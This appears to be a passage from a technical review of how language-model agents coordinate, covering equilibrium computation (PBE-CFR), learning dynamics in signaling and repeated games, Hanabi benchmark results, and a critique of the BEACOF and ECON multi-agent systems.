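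Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as the natural signal for the cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for the dog. Pairs of different models averaged well below 5. Telling the models that they were playing with an identical copy made matters worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, although it had no consistent code that its copy could have used. More recent models don't reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol removes the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 does so more often when it reasons for longer.

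The models could sometimes use words to coordinate when the payoffs gave them no way to do so. In one game, they matched A with 1 and C with 2 because letters and numbers both have an obvious order. This approach is fragile, because alphabetical order puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German. In a lever game, some models chose the lever with the highest payoff and others chose the one marked with a big red arrow.

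Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents a short written rule against relying on arbitrary conventions. In the cat and dog game, the agents now consistently removed the wall. The rule reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made agents too cautious in games where they had time to work out a convention as they played.

### Hanabi now

Language models have improved quickly at Hanabi. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with 18 to 23 for experienced human players. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, have since reached higher scores by giving newer models two hours to write a program that plays the game. The models were told to make it work with strangers, but they never saw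 the programs that other runs produced. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote its own alternative partners to test its program against.

The table compares some of these programs with off-belief learning. The test partners include two bots trained on human games and a bot that follows conventions popular among human players.

| Player | Own copy | Separate run of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Bot with human conventions |
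|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same model, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid using GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Separate training runs of off-belief learning produce almost the same way of playing, but the resulting agents score only 5.19 with the bot that uses human conventions. Reaching a single solution helps only if the partner's designer has chosen the same method, so the choice of method is itself a convention. Given a written description of the bot's conventions, Claude Fable 5.1 came close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The hybrid is a neural network trained both by self-play and to favour the moves of GPT-6 Astra's program, which follows the same conventions. It did better with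 both kinds of bot than any other player in the study.

These results look more encouraging than those of Hayler and colleagues, but Chirra and colleagues' models could revise their programs many times, whereas the earlier models had to write a program in one attempt or choose each move directly. Shared training data may also help models agree, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens in a newer version of Overcooked, yet its programs still worked together better there than those of any earlier method.

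### Settling a convention in conversation

Hanabi restricts what players can say, but most language-model agents can talk freely. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) studied how well 32 models use that freedom. Two agents had to find a route through a six-by-six maze. Each had a map with about half the squares hidden, and they had to agree on every move within 50 turns. The instructions didn't tell them how to describe a square. Their score was the fraction of the shortest route they covered, and could be negative if they ended up further from the goal.

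Half of the models solved nearly every maze when working alone with a full map. About a third of the models did significantly worse when working alone with the two half-maps. Almost every model's score fell when two copies of it had one half-map each. In one game between two copies of Grok 3, one agent wrote coordinates with the row first and the other with the column first, as in the map game above. They had no early warning of the mismatch, because the start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in either order.

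Scores also depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In the exchanges the researchers examined, o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, stating where the start was and asking for the missing squares. When GPT-4.1 mini opened without doing this, o3 partly copied its looser style.

Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the opening message before a second copy of the weaker model took its place. This raised the score substantially. When o3 joined later instead, it helped less the longer the two weaker models had been talking. o3 had seen only its own half of the map when it wrote the opening message, so it couldn't have given the weaker models the route.

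## Finding an equilibrium by computation or by learning

The delegation game is small enough to solve by guessing strategies and checking them. Games with more moves and more types have too many strategies for that. In those games, a designer can compute an equilibrium before the agents meet, or the agents can adjust to each other until neither expects to gain by changing its strategy.

### Computing an equilibrium step by step

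Konicki and colleagues built PBE-CFR to search for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in any finite game with two players. It adapts counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a method behind several strong poker programs. *Regret* is how much more a player could have earned by its best alternative choice. PBE-CFR works as follows:

1. Start with each player choosing evenly among its actions, and with beliefs spread evenly over the points in each information set.
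2. At each information set, work out what each action would be worth under the current beliefs and strategies. Subtract what the current strategy is worth, and add the difference to a running total for that action.
3. Choose the next strategy by giving each action a probability proportional to its total, ignoring negative totals. If no total is positive, choose evenly.
4. Rebuild the plausibility order, which is Bonanno's ranking of histories, from the new strategies.
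5. Update the beliefs. Use Bayes' rule at information sets that the strategies reach. Elsewhere, give equal probability to the most plausible points and none to the rest.
6. After *T* rounds of steps 2 to 5, average each player's strategies over the rounds and compute the beliefs once more.

The totals in step 2, divided by *T*, give the "believed regret" for not having chosen action *a* at information set *I*:

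*R*(*I*, *a*) = (1/*T*) Σ [*U*(*a*, μᵗ | *I*) − *U*(σᵗ, μᵗ | *I*)], summed over the rounds *t*.

Ordinary CFR also multiplies the regret at each information set by the probability that the other players' moves lead there. If they never do, the weighted regret is zero, and CFR may leave the player with a bad plan there, such as an empty threat. PBE-CFR drops this factor because a perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires a good plan at every information set.

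Following these steps by hand for the delegation game gives the results below. Weak partners attach tests half the time in round 1 and never in later rounds.

| Round | Capable partner attaches tests | Lead delegates after tests | Lead delegates after no tests | *b*(tests) | *b*(none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 to 6 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
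| 7 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 75% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

The lead is indifferent at a belief of 0.5, so it keeps delegating half the time when it sees tests. From round 3, a capable partner therefore gets 0.5 for attaching tests and 0 for leaving them off. This advantage does not outweigh the regret from the first two rounds until round 7. Once capable partners attach tests, the lead's belief jumps to 1, and play reaches the separating equilibrium by round 9.

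This result depends on how the modeller lists the types. Suppose the list has two kinds of weak partner, each with probability 0.3 and identical payoffs. The game is essentially the same, but spreading beliefs evenly over the three types now gives the lead a belief of only 1/3 that a partner with tests is capable. The lead then works alone from round 2 onward, capable partners never find tests worthwhile, and the run ends in the pooling equilibrium. Two developers who list the types differently could therefore run the same algorithm on the same game and build agents that expect different things of each other.

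Spreading beliefs evenly can also ignore evidence. In an earlier example, a message that followed unexpected tests should have raised the lead's belief from 0.5 to 0.8. PBE-CFR, as written, would leave it at 0.5, because both types sometimes send the message, so both histories keep the same rank. Konicki and colleagues require Bayes' rule only at information sets that the strategies reach.

### What the algorithm guarantees

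PBE-CFR's running time grows at most in proportion to *T* × *H* × *A*², where *H* is the number of histories in the game tree and *A* is the largest number of actions at any information set. The *A*² factor comes from ranking the actions that a strategy uses above those it doesn't. In tests, PBE-CFR usually took longer than CFR, but less than about ten times as long.

Konicki and colleagues prove that the method works for *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Regret at every information set is then at most

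(payoff range × number of actions) / √*T*.

With a payoff range of 10 and four actions, for example, 160,000 rounds are enough to guarantee a regret of 0.1 or less.

Collaboration is never zero-sum, since both agents can gain from it, so the proof would break down at step 6. Low regret in every round then doesn't guarantee that the agents' average strategies form an equilibrium. If two agents playing the map game both put the row first in 70% of rounds and both put the column first in the other 30%, they match every time and neither has any regret. But if we average each agent's strategy separately, each puts the row first with probability 0.7, independently of the other. They now match only 58% of the time, and either could raise this to 70% by always putting the row first.

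Konicki and colleagues tested the algorithm on games without this guarantee. In each round of their main test game, chance draws an outcome that neither player sees, the first player picks an action, and the second sees that action and picks its own. The rewards are random and become public at the end of the round. For each of about 1,200 games with up to four actions per move, they measured the most that a player could gain by changing its choice at a single information set. This averaged 0.0104 after 500 iterations of PBE-CFR and 0.0073 after 5,000. For about 800 games with up to five actions, the average fell from 0.0113 to 0.0096. Payoffs in these games were on the order of 10, so the remaining gains were about a thousandth of the payoffs. The algorithm evidently also works well on games that its proof doesn't cover, at least for games of this type.

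Konicki and colleagues also asked whether the extra requirements of perfect Bayesian equilibrium help when a game is too large to write out. They build a smaller model of such a game from simulations, then repeatedly solve the model, train each player to respond to the solution, and add the new behaviour to the model. In GenGoof, a game in which the second player never sees the first player's current move, solving the model with PBE-CFR mostly led to better models than solving it with CFR. In Bargain, where two players divide a pool of items and each has a private outside offer, neither method was clearly better. They suggest that this is because players in Bargain can reveal whether their outside offer is high or low, so beliefs matter little in much of the game.

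### Free text makes the tree too large

PBE-CFR has to visit every history, and free text creates a great many. If an agent has only ten sensible choices for each word of a 20-word message, it can write 10²⁰ different messages, and an exchange of four such messages has 10⁸⁰ possible histories. A computer with a terabyte of memory would run out at the thirteenth word of the first message, even if it used only one byte per history.

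A designer can compute an equilibrium only for a simplified game that stands in for a conversation like this. If the designer sorts messages into ten kinds, an exchange of six messages has a million possible histories, which is manageable. Language-model systems built on the equilibrium idea use their own approximations.

The equilibrium then depends on the sorting. In the delegation game, suppose "tests attached" covers both thorough and superficial tests. Superficial tests cost a weak partner less to produce, and if that cost is below 3, the separating equilibrium disappears. A designer who used the cost of thorough tests for the whole category would compute a separating equilibrium that real partners have reason to deviate from.

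### Learning by small improvements

A designer can also train agents together without first solving the game. In many training methods, called *first-order* methods, each agent repeatedly shifts its strategy slightly in the direction that raises its expected payoff. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) tested four such methods on games with two types, two signals and two responses, the same size as the delegation game.

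The methods reliably reached *strict* equilibria, in which each type has exactly one best signal and the receiver has exactly one best response to every signal. All four methods started from 50 random points in each game. Every run reached an equilibrium in games with one separating equilibrium, one pooling equilibrium, one of each, or two separating equilibria. The median number of rounds in these games ranged from 4 to 21, depending on the game and the method. In games with several pooling equilibria, 82% to 98% of runs reached an equilibrium.

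Equilibria that require randomising were much harder to reach. In a game whose only equilibrium has one type of sender mixing its signals, three of the methods never reached it. The fourth, optimistic mirror ascent, always reached it in the benchmark game.

The delegation game gains equilibria of this kind, including the one described earlier, when weak partners can make convincing tests for a payoff loss of 1. Agents trained by an ordinary first-order method would probably not settle on one. They might well end up with no tests and no delegation, since that outcome is a strict equilibrium whenever the lead's belief after tests is below 0.5.

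Sahitaj and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium in which every signal occurs is stable if and only if it is strict. Stable here means that small improvements lead back to the equilibrium from nearby. Their formula for how near is very cautious, and the experiments succeeded from much further away. For the separating equilibrium of the delegation game, the smallest loss from a wrong choice is 1, which a weak partner loses by attaching tests. A second quantity, which measures how quickly incentives change, is 2 × 5 / 0.4 = 25. The formula gives a distance of 1 / (2 × 25) = 0.02, which means that the probabilities of all the agents' wrong choices must add up to less than 0.01.

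When a game has several strict equilibria, the starting point determines which one the agents reach, and the method makes little difference. Both equilibria of the delegation game are strict, provided the lead's belief after unexpected tests is below 0.5. If training starts with almost no tests and a lead that ignores them, small improvements cannot move the agents out of the pooling equilibrium. The intuitive criterion rules out that equilibrium based on the reasons a partner would have to attach tests, but a first-order method uses only payoffs.

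In what Sahitaj and colleagues call honest-signaling games, each type prefers its own signal no matter how the receiver responds. These games have only one equilibrium, and under a suitable class of learning methods, the agents' average play approaches it from any starting point. The delegation game isn't an honest-signaling game, because a capable partner would rather skip the tests if the lead delegated anyway.

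### Learning from play

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly might also reach an equilibrium by learning to predict one another. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response. The paper proves that if the initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, the players eventually predict future play accurately and therefore play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

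In an earlier version of the paper, Kalai and Lehrer express the condition on beliefs as a "grain of truth", meaning that each player must give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy its opponent has chosen. Suppose the lead gives probability 0.01 to tit-for-tat and 0.99 to a partner that tosses a coin each round. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, each round halves the odds that it is tossing a coin, so after ten rounds the lead's belief in tit-for-tat is about 0.91. If the lead had started with a probability of zero, no amount of evidence could have raised it.

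The result also applies to games with hidden types. If players follow an equilibrium of a repeated game in which they don't know each other's payoffs, their play eventually matches an equilibrium of the same game with known payoffs.

Learning can settle down even when each agent is trying to predict another that is also learning. This is possible because an agent that changes its behaviour in response to what it sees still follows one fixed rule from histories to actions, and its partner can learn about that rule.

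However, the partner must already consider that rule possible, which is a demanding requirement. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) reviews the economist John Nachbar's 1997 result that players often cannot both keep a grain of truth and play best responses after every possible history, including those that never occur.

The map game illustrates the difficulty. Both agents switched orders, which no partner on either agent's list would do. We could add to both lists a type that switches after a mismatch, but that would change each agent's best response, and therefore the behaviour that the other agent's list needs to include.

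*Impossibility of predicting* builds on Nachbar's work and strengthens the negative result. In some very simple games with hidden information, the players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium.

In 2022 Thomas Norman found a partial way out. According to Kang, Norman's insight was that players only have to predict and respond well along the path that play actually takes, not after histories that never arise. This avoids the contradiction except in games where every player would do worse by committing to a single action, against the best response to it, than it could by randomising. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player that commits to a single move loses to the best response, but could break even on average by randomising. The prisoner's dilemma and the map game don't belong to this class.

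### Wrong beliefs that survive

Agents that learn only from what happens in play can remain wrong about situations that never arise. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and play never contradicts those beliefs, though they may be wrong in this way. Sahitaj and colleagues cite older warnings, including one in a 1993 paper by Fudenberg and Levine, that learning in games played over time may lead only to an equilibrium of this kind, not to a Nash equilibrium.

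Suppose the lead in the delegation game would delegate to a partner that attached tests, but capable partners believe the lead ignores tests. They attach none, so the lead works alone, and neither side sees anything that contradicts its beliefs. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because a capable partner would gain 2 by attaching tests. The intuitive criterion doesn't help, because it corrects how the lead interprets tests, which is already sensible, and not the partner's mistaken belief about how the lead would respond.

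One experiment would reveal the mistake. Suppose a capable partner expects to be offered *n* jobs and believes the lead responds to tests with probability *p*. Trying tests on the first job gains 2*n* with probability *p* and otherwise loses 1, so it is worthwhile if *p* is more than 1/(2*n* + 1). This threshold is 1/3 for a single job but about 0.05 for ten. Agents that expect a long relationship therefore have more reason to experiment, while those that meet once may never discover the mistake.

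### Agents that sample from their beliefs

Kalai and Lehrer's players always choose the best action given everything they believe. Kang argues that this describes language-model agents poorly, since they choose their words partly at random, and replaces it with "posterior-sampling best response". At each point, the agent randomly draws one hypothesis about its partner's strategy, weighted by its current beliefs, and plays a best response to that hypothesis alone.

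Acting on a single guess loses little once the agent is fairly sure. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most the probability that two independent draws from the agent's beliefs would give different hypotheses. If the agent gives one strategy a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, this bound is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. At 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.02.

Kang proves that two or more such agents eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, under these assumptions:

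- The game is outside the class that Norman's result excludes.
- Each agent considers a finite menu of strategies, which includes its partner's actual strategy with a positive initial probability.
- As play continues, the agent's beliefs concentrate on strategies that have the same consequences for its future payoffs as the true one.
- The agent carries out the plan it has chosen.

More precisely, for any margin of error ε, the pattern of future play eventually stays, with probability 1, within ε of what some approximate Nash equilibrium would produce. In an approximate equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Kang extends it to agents that have to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations.

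The second assumption is the hardest to meet with an unfamiliar partner. If the partner is also learning, its strategy is its entire learning rule, and a short menu of patterns such as "always cooperate" or "take turns" may not contain anything equivalent. Kang's argument that beliefs concentrate as required applies to the small menus designed for the tests, where a single wrong prediction rules out a strategy.

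Even when all the assumptions hold, the agents need not reach a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because the theorem covers only the path that play takes. The theorem still holds if an agent has a foolish plan for a situation that never arises, or an absurd belief about it. For example, a reviewer's empty threat to redo every submission could keep its partners compliant forever, and play would still match a Nash equilibrium.

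### Testing the theorem on a language model

Kang tested these ideas on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, by having two copies of it play five repeated games. One was the prisoner's dilemma. In the others, two players chose between two meeting points that they ranked differently, two shops decided when to run promotions, a helper's support tempted the recipient to shirk, and a seller could secretly lower quality. Each match lasted at least 200 rounds, and from then on had a 0.75 probability of continuing after each round. Kang ran 20 matches per condition and scored rounds 190 to 200.

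The model made its decisions by one of three rules. Under the *direct* rule, it named an action with its reasoning switched off. Under the *predict-then-act* rule, it first predicted the other player's next move and responded to that prediction. Under the *sampling* rule, it picked from a menu the strategy that the other player seemed to be following. A program then simulated several replies to that strategy and chose the best.

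Kang first counted how often the players' moves fitted any equilibrium of a single round or of the repeated game. All three rules scored 100% in every game, except that the direct rule scored 0% in the seller's game. The test is lenient, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count as successes in the prisoner's dilemma, and half of all possible pairs of moves count as successes in four of the five games.

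The second test was whether the players could keep up a particular cooperative pattern, backed by punishments for breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, an exploited player would defect for three rounds and then forgive. The table shows how often play followed the pattern when the players knew the payoffs and when they had to learn them from noisy private observations.

| Game | Direct, known | Predict-then-act, known | Sampling, known | Direct, unknown | Predict-then-act, unknown | Sampling, unknown |
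|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting points | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Promotions | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Helper | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| Seller | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

Kang's theory predicts the gap. An agent that looks only one move ahead can settle into an equilibrium of the single round, but in the prisoner's dilemma that equilibrium is mutual defection. To sustain cooperation, the agent has to consider the future payoffs it would lose by defecting now.

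However, the players did not discover these patterns themselves. Under all three rules, the prompt described the cooperative pattern and told each player to expect the other to follow it. The high scores show that players using the sampling rule can carry out an equilibrium that both already expect, which is easier than finding one with a stranger. The program that simulated the replies also contributed to the scores, since the model only had to recognise a strategy. And because both players were copies of one model with the same menu of strategies, neither faced a partner whose strategy was missing from the menu.

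### Cooperating instead of reaching the single-round equilibrium

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* that agents based on Gemini Pro moved away from a Nash equilibrium and towards cooperation. The agents bid for shares of a resource in one game and chose production quantities in another.

In the production game, each of two agents earns its quantity times (15 − total quantity). In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both produce 5 and earn 25. If both produce 3.75, each earns about 28.1, but either could earn about 31.6 by raising its quantity alone. The agents started at 5. One cut its quantity to 4 in round 2, the other followed, and by round 5 both produced 3.75. When the experimenters made one agent overproduce, the other retaliated, then returned to 3.75 after the first agent cut its output.

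This contradicts Kang less than it seems. The agents departed from the equilibrium of a single round, but in a game that may always continue, cooperation backed by punishment can also be a Nash equilibrium. Yao and colleagues' games had a known last round, which would normally rule out cooperation by backward induction. But the agents didn't know each other's payoffs, and doubts about a partner's type can sustain cooperation until shortly before the end, as Kreps and colleagues showed for the prisoner's dilemma. The agents behaved roughly this way. One began to raise its quantity in the second-to-last round and played its exact best response in the last.

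Yao and colleagues instead explain the cooperation by supposing that each agent gives some weight to the other's payoff and dislikes unequal quantities. The agents often mentioned fairness in their written reasoning. In the model, the weight on the other's payoff rises from 0 to 1 as trust builds, then drops to 0 in the last round. An agent that cared about its partner for the partner's own sake would have no reason to stop caring in the last round, so the drop fits strategic cooperation better.

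The results also depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximise only their current-round payoff converged to the single-round equilibrium. Agents told only to maximise their total payoff changed their actions very slowly, and their final actions depended on their initial ones. In the resource game, the prompt that produced cooperation stated that everyone would gain from lower bids and instructed the agent to signal with a low bid, match a partner that did the same, and punish one that didn't. As in Kang's second test, the agents were following a strategy they had been given.

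Groups of more than two agents cooperated only if each agent could see what each of the others did. When they saw only the total, they behaved somewhat erratically. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents are not entirely rational, because an agent needs only the total to work out its own payoff. In a repeated game, though, an agent has a good reason to want the individual figures, because it can't tell from the total who broke the arrangement.

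## Language-model systems designed around beliefs and equilibrium

PBE-CFR needs every payoff before it can start. When agents argue a court case or discuss a diagnosis, nobody can specify the payoffs in advance, so some designers have another language model supply them during the conversation.

In *Belief-Driven Multi-Agent Collaboration via Approximate Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium for Social Simulation*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BEACOF, a system that simulates trials, medical consultations and everyday conversation. They argue that agents in earlier systems either always cooperate, and so repeat each other's mistakes, or always argue, and so get stuck. BEACOF's agents decide in every round whether to cooperate.

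### How BEACOF works

An agent's type is a list of abilities, such as logic, rhetoric and empathy, each a number between 0 and 1. It stays fixed, and the other agents can't see it. In each round an agent chooses cooperation, competition or "coopetition", which mixes partial agreement with rebuttal, and writes a message in that spirit. A separate language model, the coordinator, runs the game. A round goes like this:

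1. The coordinator reads the history and rates each strategy for each agent from 0 to 10. These ratings are the payoffs.
2. It predicts how likely each agent is to choose each strategy, and sends the payoffs and predictions to everyone.
3. Each agent picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff, given the predictions.
4. The agent writes its message. Its prompt contains its role, its estimates of the others' abilities, the payoffs, the predictions and the strategy it has picked.
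5. The coordinator scores the message on each ability from 0 to 1 and states how confident it is in the score.
6. The other agents use the score to update their estimates of the writer's abilities.

The discussion ends after four rounds, or earlier if at least one agent's estimates have moved by less than 0.05 for three rounds in a row.

The update in step 6 is a weighted average:

new estimate = (old weight × old estimate + confidence × score) / (old weight + confidence).

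Every estimate starts at 0.5 with a weight of 0.5. Suppose the coordinator gives a lawyer's first message 0.9 for logic, with a confidence of 0.8. The other agents' estimate of the lawyer's logic becomes

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) / (0.5 + 0.8) = 0.97 / 1.3 ≈ 0.75.

The weight then becomes λ × old weight + confidence, where λ, between 0 and 1, makes older evidence count for less. With λ = 0.9, the new weight is 0.45 + 0.8 = 1.25. If the lawyer's second message scores only 0.3, again with a confidence of 0.8, the estimate falls to about 0.57.

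This is a sensible way to track a quantity through noisy measurements. It matches Bayes' rule exactly if λ is 1, the uncertainty and the measurement errors follow normal distributions, and the weights match their precision.

### Beliefs that come from a judge

Fang and colleagues regard belief consistency as "structurally guaranteed" by the update formula and test only sequential rationality. But perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires beliefs to follow from the players' strategies, which the formula does not include.

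*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) describes a system that meets the requirement. In its game, a defender knows which of several assets is the real one and an attacker does not. After each of the defender's moves, the attacker updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using, for each asset, the probability that the defender would have made that move if that asset were the real one. To do this, the attacker needs a view of the defender's strategy.

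BEACOF's belief update has no term for how likely an able or a weak lawyer was to make a given choice, so a partner's choice can't work as a signal the way attaching tests does in the delegation game. If able lawyers chose competition more often than weak ones, seeing a lawyer choose it should raise an agent's belief that the lawyer was able, even before anyone judged the argument. BEACOF's coordinator sees the choice when it scores the message, but the update doesn't make this inference.

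BEACOF does satisfy some of the narrower conditions. In Fudenberg and Tirole's definition, as Konicki and colleagues set it out, all types of a player must hold the same beliefs about the others, and beliefs about different players must stay independent. BEACOF's agents all begin with the same estimates, receive the same scores and apply the same rule, and a score for one agent never changes the estimate of another. But the agents have almost nothing to infer, because the coordinator has done the inference for them. Two agents from different developers would first need a judge that both sides trusted.

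The ability estimates also affect the decisions less than the equations suggest. In Fang and colleagues' equation for choosing a strategy, the predictions depend on these estimates. In their algorithm, however, the coordinator makes the predictions from the history and the payoffs, and the algorithm uses an agent's own estimates only in that agent's writing prompt and in the stopping rule. The history includes past scores, so the coordinator may still receive the evidence behind the estimates.

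In Fang and colleagues' main example, two agents discuss a patient, and the first settles on polycystic ovary syndrome although parts of the history don't fit. The second agrees. In round 2, the coordinator detects that the exchange is adding little, the second agent's estimate of the first agent falls, and the second agent switches from cooperation to coopetition. The two then reach the right diagnosis. Fang and colleagues attribute the switch to the fall in the estimate, but under the algorithm as written, the switch must have come from the coordinator's new payoffs and predictions.

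### Best responses to a payoff for one round

Sequential rationality requires a plan that is best from the current point onward, but BEACOF's agents maximise only the payoff for the current round. An agent that challenges a diagnosis might get a low payoff in that round but learn from the reply whether its partner knows the subject. Ad hoc teamwork algorithms such as HBA include that information in the action's value, while BEACOF includes it only if the coordinator happens to allow for it in the ratings.

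The payoffs may not describe a game. In the equations, an agent's payoff depends on what every agent chooses. The coordinator, however, is prompted to give one number per agent and strategy, so it might rate competition at 8 for the defence lawyer whatever the prosecutor does. The predictions in step 2 then make no difference, because the defence lawyer takes the strategy with the highest number.

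An assessment must also cover situations that never arise. BEACOF's formula produces an estimate after any message, however surprising, because the coordinator always supplies a score. But the system works out choices only for the history that has occurred. It does not specify what an agent would do after a message that was never sent, so there is no way to check the agent's plans for empty threats.

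To test sequential rationality, Fang and colleagues measured the agents' average regret on the payoff scale from 0 to 10.

| Model | Court debate | Everyday conversation | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.772 | 0.404 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.535 | 0.742 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.446 | 0.251 | 0.031 |

They state that average regret stays below 0.5. The mean of all nine figures is 0.38, but three of the nine are above 0.5. It is also hard to say whether 0.5 is small. If the coordinator rated the three strategies at 7, 7.5 and 8, an agent that chose among them at random would have an average regret of 0.5.

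The coordinator sets these payoffs, so low regret shows only that agents mostly do what the coordinator rates highly. They might still have won more cases or answered more questions by choosing differently. It is also odd that regret is above zero, since an agent that had one rating per strategy and always took the highest would have no regret. Either the agents sometimes ignored the ratings, or the regret calculation used different payoffs from the ones the agents saw.

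### A convergence result for endless discussions

Fang and colleagues also argue that the estimates settle close to the agents' true abilities. They assume that the coordinator's scores are right on average and that the number of rounds grows without limit. Under these assumptions, the variance of the remaining error is proportional to 1 − λ.

The experiments stop at four rounds. With λ = 0.9 and a steady confidence of 0.8, the weight behind an estimate would eventually level off at 8, but after four rounds it has reached only about 3.1. A new score makes up 24% of the estimate in round 4, compared with 9% in the long run, so one unlucky score can still move the estimate a good deal. The stopping rule requires three rounds with little change in the estimates, so it can save at most one of the four rounds, and only if the estimates barely move from the start.

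The assumption about the scores is harder to defend. A coordinator that runs on the same model as the agents may make the same mistakes. If it also accepts the wrong diagnosis, it will give high scores to the agent that proposed that diagnosis, and more rounds will only increase confidence in that agent's ability.

Fang and colleagues argue in their defence that exact inference over many continuous abilities is intractable. They claim only an approximation, in which a language model's reasoning replaces the exact calculation of expected payoffs and a bell curve replaces the full distribution of beliefs. They also call the system "inspired by" perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a more modest description than their paper's title gives.

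They are right about the computation, but the missing pieces are not the parts that require the most of it. With two levels of ability and three strategies, six probabilities describe how an agent's type affects its choice, and a designer could estimate them from past discussions. The agents could then learn about a partner from its choice of strategy as well as from its score.

### What BEACOF achieved

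Fang and colleagues tested the system on 100 criminal cases, 100 conversations between agents with assigned personas, and 200 medical exam questions. They compared it with CAMEL, whose agents always cooperate, and MAD, whose agents always debate. On the medical questions, they also compared it with ReConcile, whose agents discuss and vote. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B, in percent.

| Measure | CAMEL | MAD | ReConcile | BEACOF |
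|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions: correct answers | 84.83 | 71.83 | 73.25 | 84.67 |
| Court: relevant laws cited (F1 score) | 22.50 | 39.43 | – | 41.43 |
| Court: correct charge | 78.00 | 96.33 | – | 94.33 |
| Court: correct prison term | 35.00 | 53.67 | – | 49.86 |
| Court: correct fine | 57.33 | 56.67 | – | 50.67 |
| Conversation: diversity of wording | 28.44 | 31.29 | – | 41.52 |
| Conversation: contradictions of persona (lower is better) | 29.72 | 26.04 | – | 13.30 |

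The F1 score combines how many of the cited laws were relevant with how many of the relevant laws the agents cited.

BEACOF and CAMEL score about the same on the medical questions. The gap between them is less than half a percentage point, which is the value of one question. Their scores are also close with the other models, at 52.23% for BEACOF and 52.17% for CAMEL with Llama, and 55.50% and 54.50% with Gemma. Fang and colleagues highlight a gain of more than 24 points, but that gain is over MAD, which does badly on these questions with every model.

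On court cases, BEACOF cites the relevant laws somewhat better than MAD but does worse on the charge, the prison term and the fine. Its clearest success is in conversation, where it contradicts itself half as often as MAD, though the advantage is less than one point with the two smaller models.

BEACOF's practical benefit seems to be that a designer who doesn't know whether a task calls for agreement or argument can use it and often get results close to those of the better approach. This benefit doesn't require an equilibrium.

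The best evidence that the belief updates help comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to measure its effect. When Fang and colleagues switched off the belief updates with Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score on the court task fell from 16.87 to 10.58. When they held each agent's strategy fixed instead, the diversity of wording on the conversation task fell from 36.85 to 32.48.

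The first result may overstate the benefit of updating beliefs. The F1 score of 10.58 without updates is also well below CAMEL's 14.27 and MAD's 13.43 on the same model, and neither of those systems has beliefs to update. Switching off the updates therefore seems to have hurt performance in some other way. Perhaps a prompt that rates every opponent at a constant 0.5 misleads the agents. The stopping rule could also contribute, because estimates that never change would end every debate after three rounds. Giving the agents real scores in shuffled order would test whether the accuracy of their beliefs matters. If the F1 score stayed near 16.87, the agents would be benefiting from changing feedback in the prompt rather than from accurate beliefs.

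### ECON: an equilibrium between settings

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Debate to Equilibrium*, aimed for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium rather than a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In their system, ECON, a coordinator reads a question and writes a short strategy for solving it that does not include the answer. Three other language models, the executors, each answer without seeing the others' work, and the coordinator combines their answers. Bayesian Nash equilibrium is the weaker solution concept, but it suits the executors well because they in effect all move at once.

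An executor's type is its local history, meaning its own past actions and observations. This fits Harsanyi's definition, but all the executors see the same question, strategy and combined answer, so each has little private information beyond its own past actions.

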